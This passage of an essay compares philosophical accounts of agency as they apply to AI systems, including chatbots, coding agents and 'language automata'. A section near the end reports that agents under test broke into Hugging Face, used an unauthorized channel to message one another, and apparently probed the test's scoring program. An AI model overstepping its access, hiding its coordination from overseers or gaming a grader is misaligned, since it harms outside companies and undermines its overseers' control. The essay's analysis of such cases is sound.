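The three conditions and Butlin's criterion agree only about the thermostat. The three conditions require that a system's activity help to keep it in existence, whereas Butlin's criterion requires that the system learned to produce its outputs for their later effects. Bacteria and slime moulds maintain themselves, but there is no good evidence that they learn in this way. The machines may learn in this way but don't maintain themselves. A rat that learns to press a lever for the food it lives on would count as an agent on all four accounts. Perhaps each account seems plausible because people based the idea of an agent on animals, which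 both maintain themselves and learn.

The evidence needed to show that something is an agent differs between Butlin's criterion and the three conditions. If an experiment showed that a slime mould repeats movements because they led to food, the slime mould would probably count as an agent under Butlin's criterion. A game-playing system would not meet the three conditions however much its score improved.

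Defenders of the accounts reach both verdicts on the chatbot. They mostly agree on how developers train chatbots but disagree about whether a standard that developers chose is enough for agency.

Adding an energy budget doesn't satisfy the three conditions, because OpenLife's researchers set the budget and could replace it. On the scale-free account, it only adds one more quantity that the system tries to control. From the intentional stance, knowing about the budget helps predict that the agent will save money.

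The scale-free account and the intentional stance don't firmly exclude any of the seven. They can rank systems, but they would need an added cut-off to mark where minimal agency begins.

### A language automaton

Barandiaran and Almendros acknowledge that some philosophers would call a chatbot an agent. On these philosophers' view, having a mind consists in drawing inferences from representations of the world, so a chatbot that infers from a weather forecast that you need an umbrella could well count as an agent. Barandiaran and Almendros reject this view because it doesn't distinguish an action from any other output.

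They propose to call the chatbot a language automaton instead. An automaton carries out operations, which are sequences of events that someone else has defined to reach an end state. An agent performs actions, which it defines itself. A "task" can be either. Translating a letter, for example, is an action when a translator does it and an operation when a language model does.

Unlike a mechanical loom, a language automaton can follow goals expressed in ordinary language, give such commands to itself or to other models, and partly check whether the result matches the request. Barandiaran and Almendros think this brings it closest to human agency. They also call it a "library-that-talks" because its answers draw on a huge body of human writing. The user supplies part of the conversation, somewhat as people do when they imagine an absent friend's replies, but the automaton's replies come from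 outside the user's mind.

The proposal also concerns human agency. Unlike a notebook, which only stores a writer's thoughts, a program that completes sentences may use the writer's earlier text to suggest a phrase close to the one they were about to type. The writer accepts the phrase and regards it as their own. Barandiaran and Almendros call this "midtended" agency, because the intention forms partly between the person and the program. They also worry about power, because institutions have depended on people who could refuse to cooperate, and automata that take over these people's work remove that check.

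Barandiaran and Almendros warn about the phrase "stochastic parrot", which Emily Bender and colleagues used for language models in 2021. They object that parrots are living agents with abilities that language models lack, and that language models can do far more than recombine words by chance. A brain's neurons can also be described as probabilistic, so such a description doesn't settle what the whole system can do. Barandiaran and Almendros also think that language models have real effects, which people may overlook if they see exaggerated belief in AI as the only danger and assume that correcting it would remove the danger.

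Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, agrees that language models have no norms of their own but puts more emphasis on the people who use them. In Fenoglio's account, people alone decide whether an output is correct and take responsibility for it, and they mistakenly project agency onto the model. This mistake becomes more serious as models become more capable, but it is still a mistake. Fenoglio wants guardrails despite denying that models are agents. The account applies better to conversation than to tool use, because a command that deletes a database takes effect whether or not a person reads it or accepts it as correct.

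### Profiles in place of a verdict

Another response to the disagreement is to describe several features of a system separately. Leonard Dung's *Understanding Artificial Agency* proposes five: goal-directedness, autonomy, direct impact on the surrounding world, long-term planning and acting for reasons. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) include the complexity of a system's goals and the range of roles and tasks in which it works well (its generality). They chose features that matter for governance. For instance, a system that can handle complex goals in many fields could replace more human labour.

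López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026) stay closer to biology. They distinguish four conditions and describe how a system can fall short of each:

- Autonomy requires a system to rebuild the constraints it needs to continue. A hurricane doesn't do this.
- Goal-directedness requires its organization to favour states in which it can survive. Having a target that someone else set isn't enough.
- Agency requires a structure, produced by the system itself, that adjusts its behaviour to possible futures. A thermostat only corrects a variable that its designers selected.
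- Open-endedness requires the ability to change what the system senses, what it can do and what counts as success. Adjusting parameters within a fixed task isn't enough.

They don't treat these as successive stages. Chemists have made vesicles, tiny synthetic compartments, that grow and reproduce without being agents in this sense.

López-Díaz and Gershenson also suggest ways to measure such differences. One is the Semantic Closure Index, which concerns "interpreters", the parts that connect a signal to an effect. Each interpreter gets a weight for its importance to the system's survival. The index is

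(total weight of the working interpreters that the system itself maintains) / (total weight of all interpreters).

Suppose a coding agent has three interpreters: the model's weights (importance 6), the scaffold's code (3) and the agent's notes (1). If the agent maintains only its notes, the index is 1/10 = 0.1. If it also maintains its scaffold, the index is (1 + 3)/10 = 0.4. A bacterium should score close to 1 because it makes its own receptors and enzymes.

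The example also shows why the index is hard to apply to software. The weights should reflect what matters for survival, but a coding agent has no clear equivalent of survival, so the numbers above measure importance for the task. The result also depends on what counts as part of the agent, since the company that runs it maintains all three interpreters. López-Díaz and Gershenson call their measures preliminary and say that none is sufficient alone. They think current AI systems can be very skilled while lacking needs and interpreters of their own, but they don't rule out more lifelike machines.

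Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil think profiles can't replace a threshold, because people treat agents differently from machines. They argue that people rely on machines but can trust an agent like themselves to work unsupervised, so people should keep fail-safes in place if language models only resemble agents. But people also take precautions against the agent in their own example, a cat that pushes things off tables, by putting their mugs away. Being an agent doesn't make a system trustworthy, and whether it needs fail-safes depends on what it is likely to do.

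### What the Hugging Face incident shows

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during a test of their hacking abilities. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to OpenAI's August report, the company discovered on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible.

METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, published an independent investigation in August. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized board. METR concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test's scoring program worked, rather than steal the answers.

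The agents came close to meeting only one of the three conditions, asymmetry, because a new channel between agents changes what can affect each of them later. They failed the other two but still coordinated and harmed an outside company, so failing the biological conditions doesn't limit what a system can do.

Barandiaran and Almendros asked whether a system could complete long tasks efficiently without genuine agency. They pointed out that errors accumulate when no person corrects them. If each step succeeds 98% of the time, a 50-step task succeeds only about 36% of the time (0.98⁵⁰). An agent that corrects half of its errors would succeed about 61% of the time. Frequent failure by single agents is also weak protection against a large group. If 700 agents each had an independent 1% chance of finding a way into a system, the chance that at least one would succeed is 1 − 0.99⁷⁰⁰, or about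 99.9%. Real agents that share messages aren't independent, and sharing what they find could make them more or less successful.

### Which uses of "agent" need the biological conditions

Someone who decides which servers an agent may reach needs to know what it can do and how it behaves, such as its tools, its skills, how long it can work unsupervised and what it has done when its instructions were unclear. An employer who wants to know which jobs it could take over needs the same information. For these purposes, it doesn't matter whether the agent produces itself.

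The biological conditions matter for whether anything can go well or badly for the system itself. If they are right, ending an OpenLife agent's run frustrates no need of its own, though there may be other reasons to care about the agent. The conditions also matter for predicting resistance to shutdown, because constitutive self-preservation requires the system to have its own norms. They matter, too, for Barandiaran and Almendros's claim that agency is a step towards having a mind, which is about the kind of agency from which minds evolved.

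Neither meeting the three conditions nor being skilled makes a system responsible for what it does. A bacterium meets all three, but nobody blames it for an infection. In Fenoglio's account, taking on a commitment requires taking part in a practice in which others can challenge and sanction whoever made the commitment. If a coding agent causes damage, its operator can delete it, but a court can order only the operator to pay.

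*Understanding Large Language Models through the Lens of Artificial Agency* argues that AI researchers should call a system an "agent" only if things can be "up to" it. That would prevent some confusion, but the engineering use of the word is now so common that few people are likely to give it up. Barandiaran and Almendros, by contrast, accept that language models with suitable additions may already deserve the name "autonomous agent", if it means only an automatic system that performs a series of tasks efficiently.
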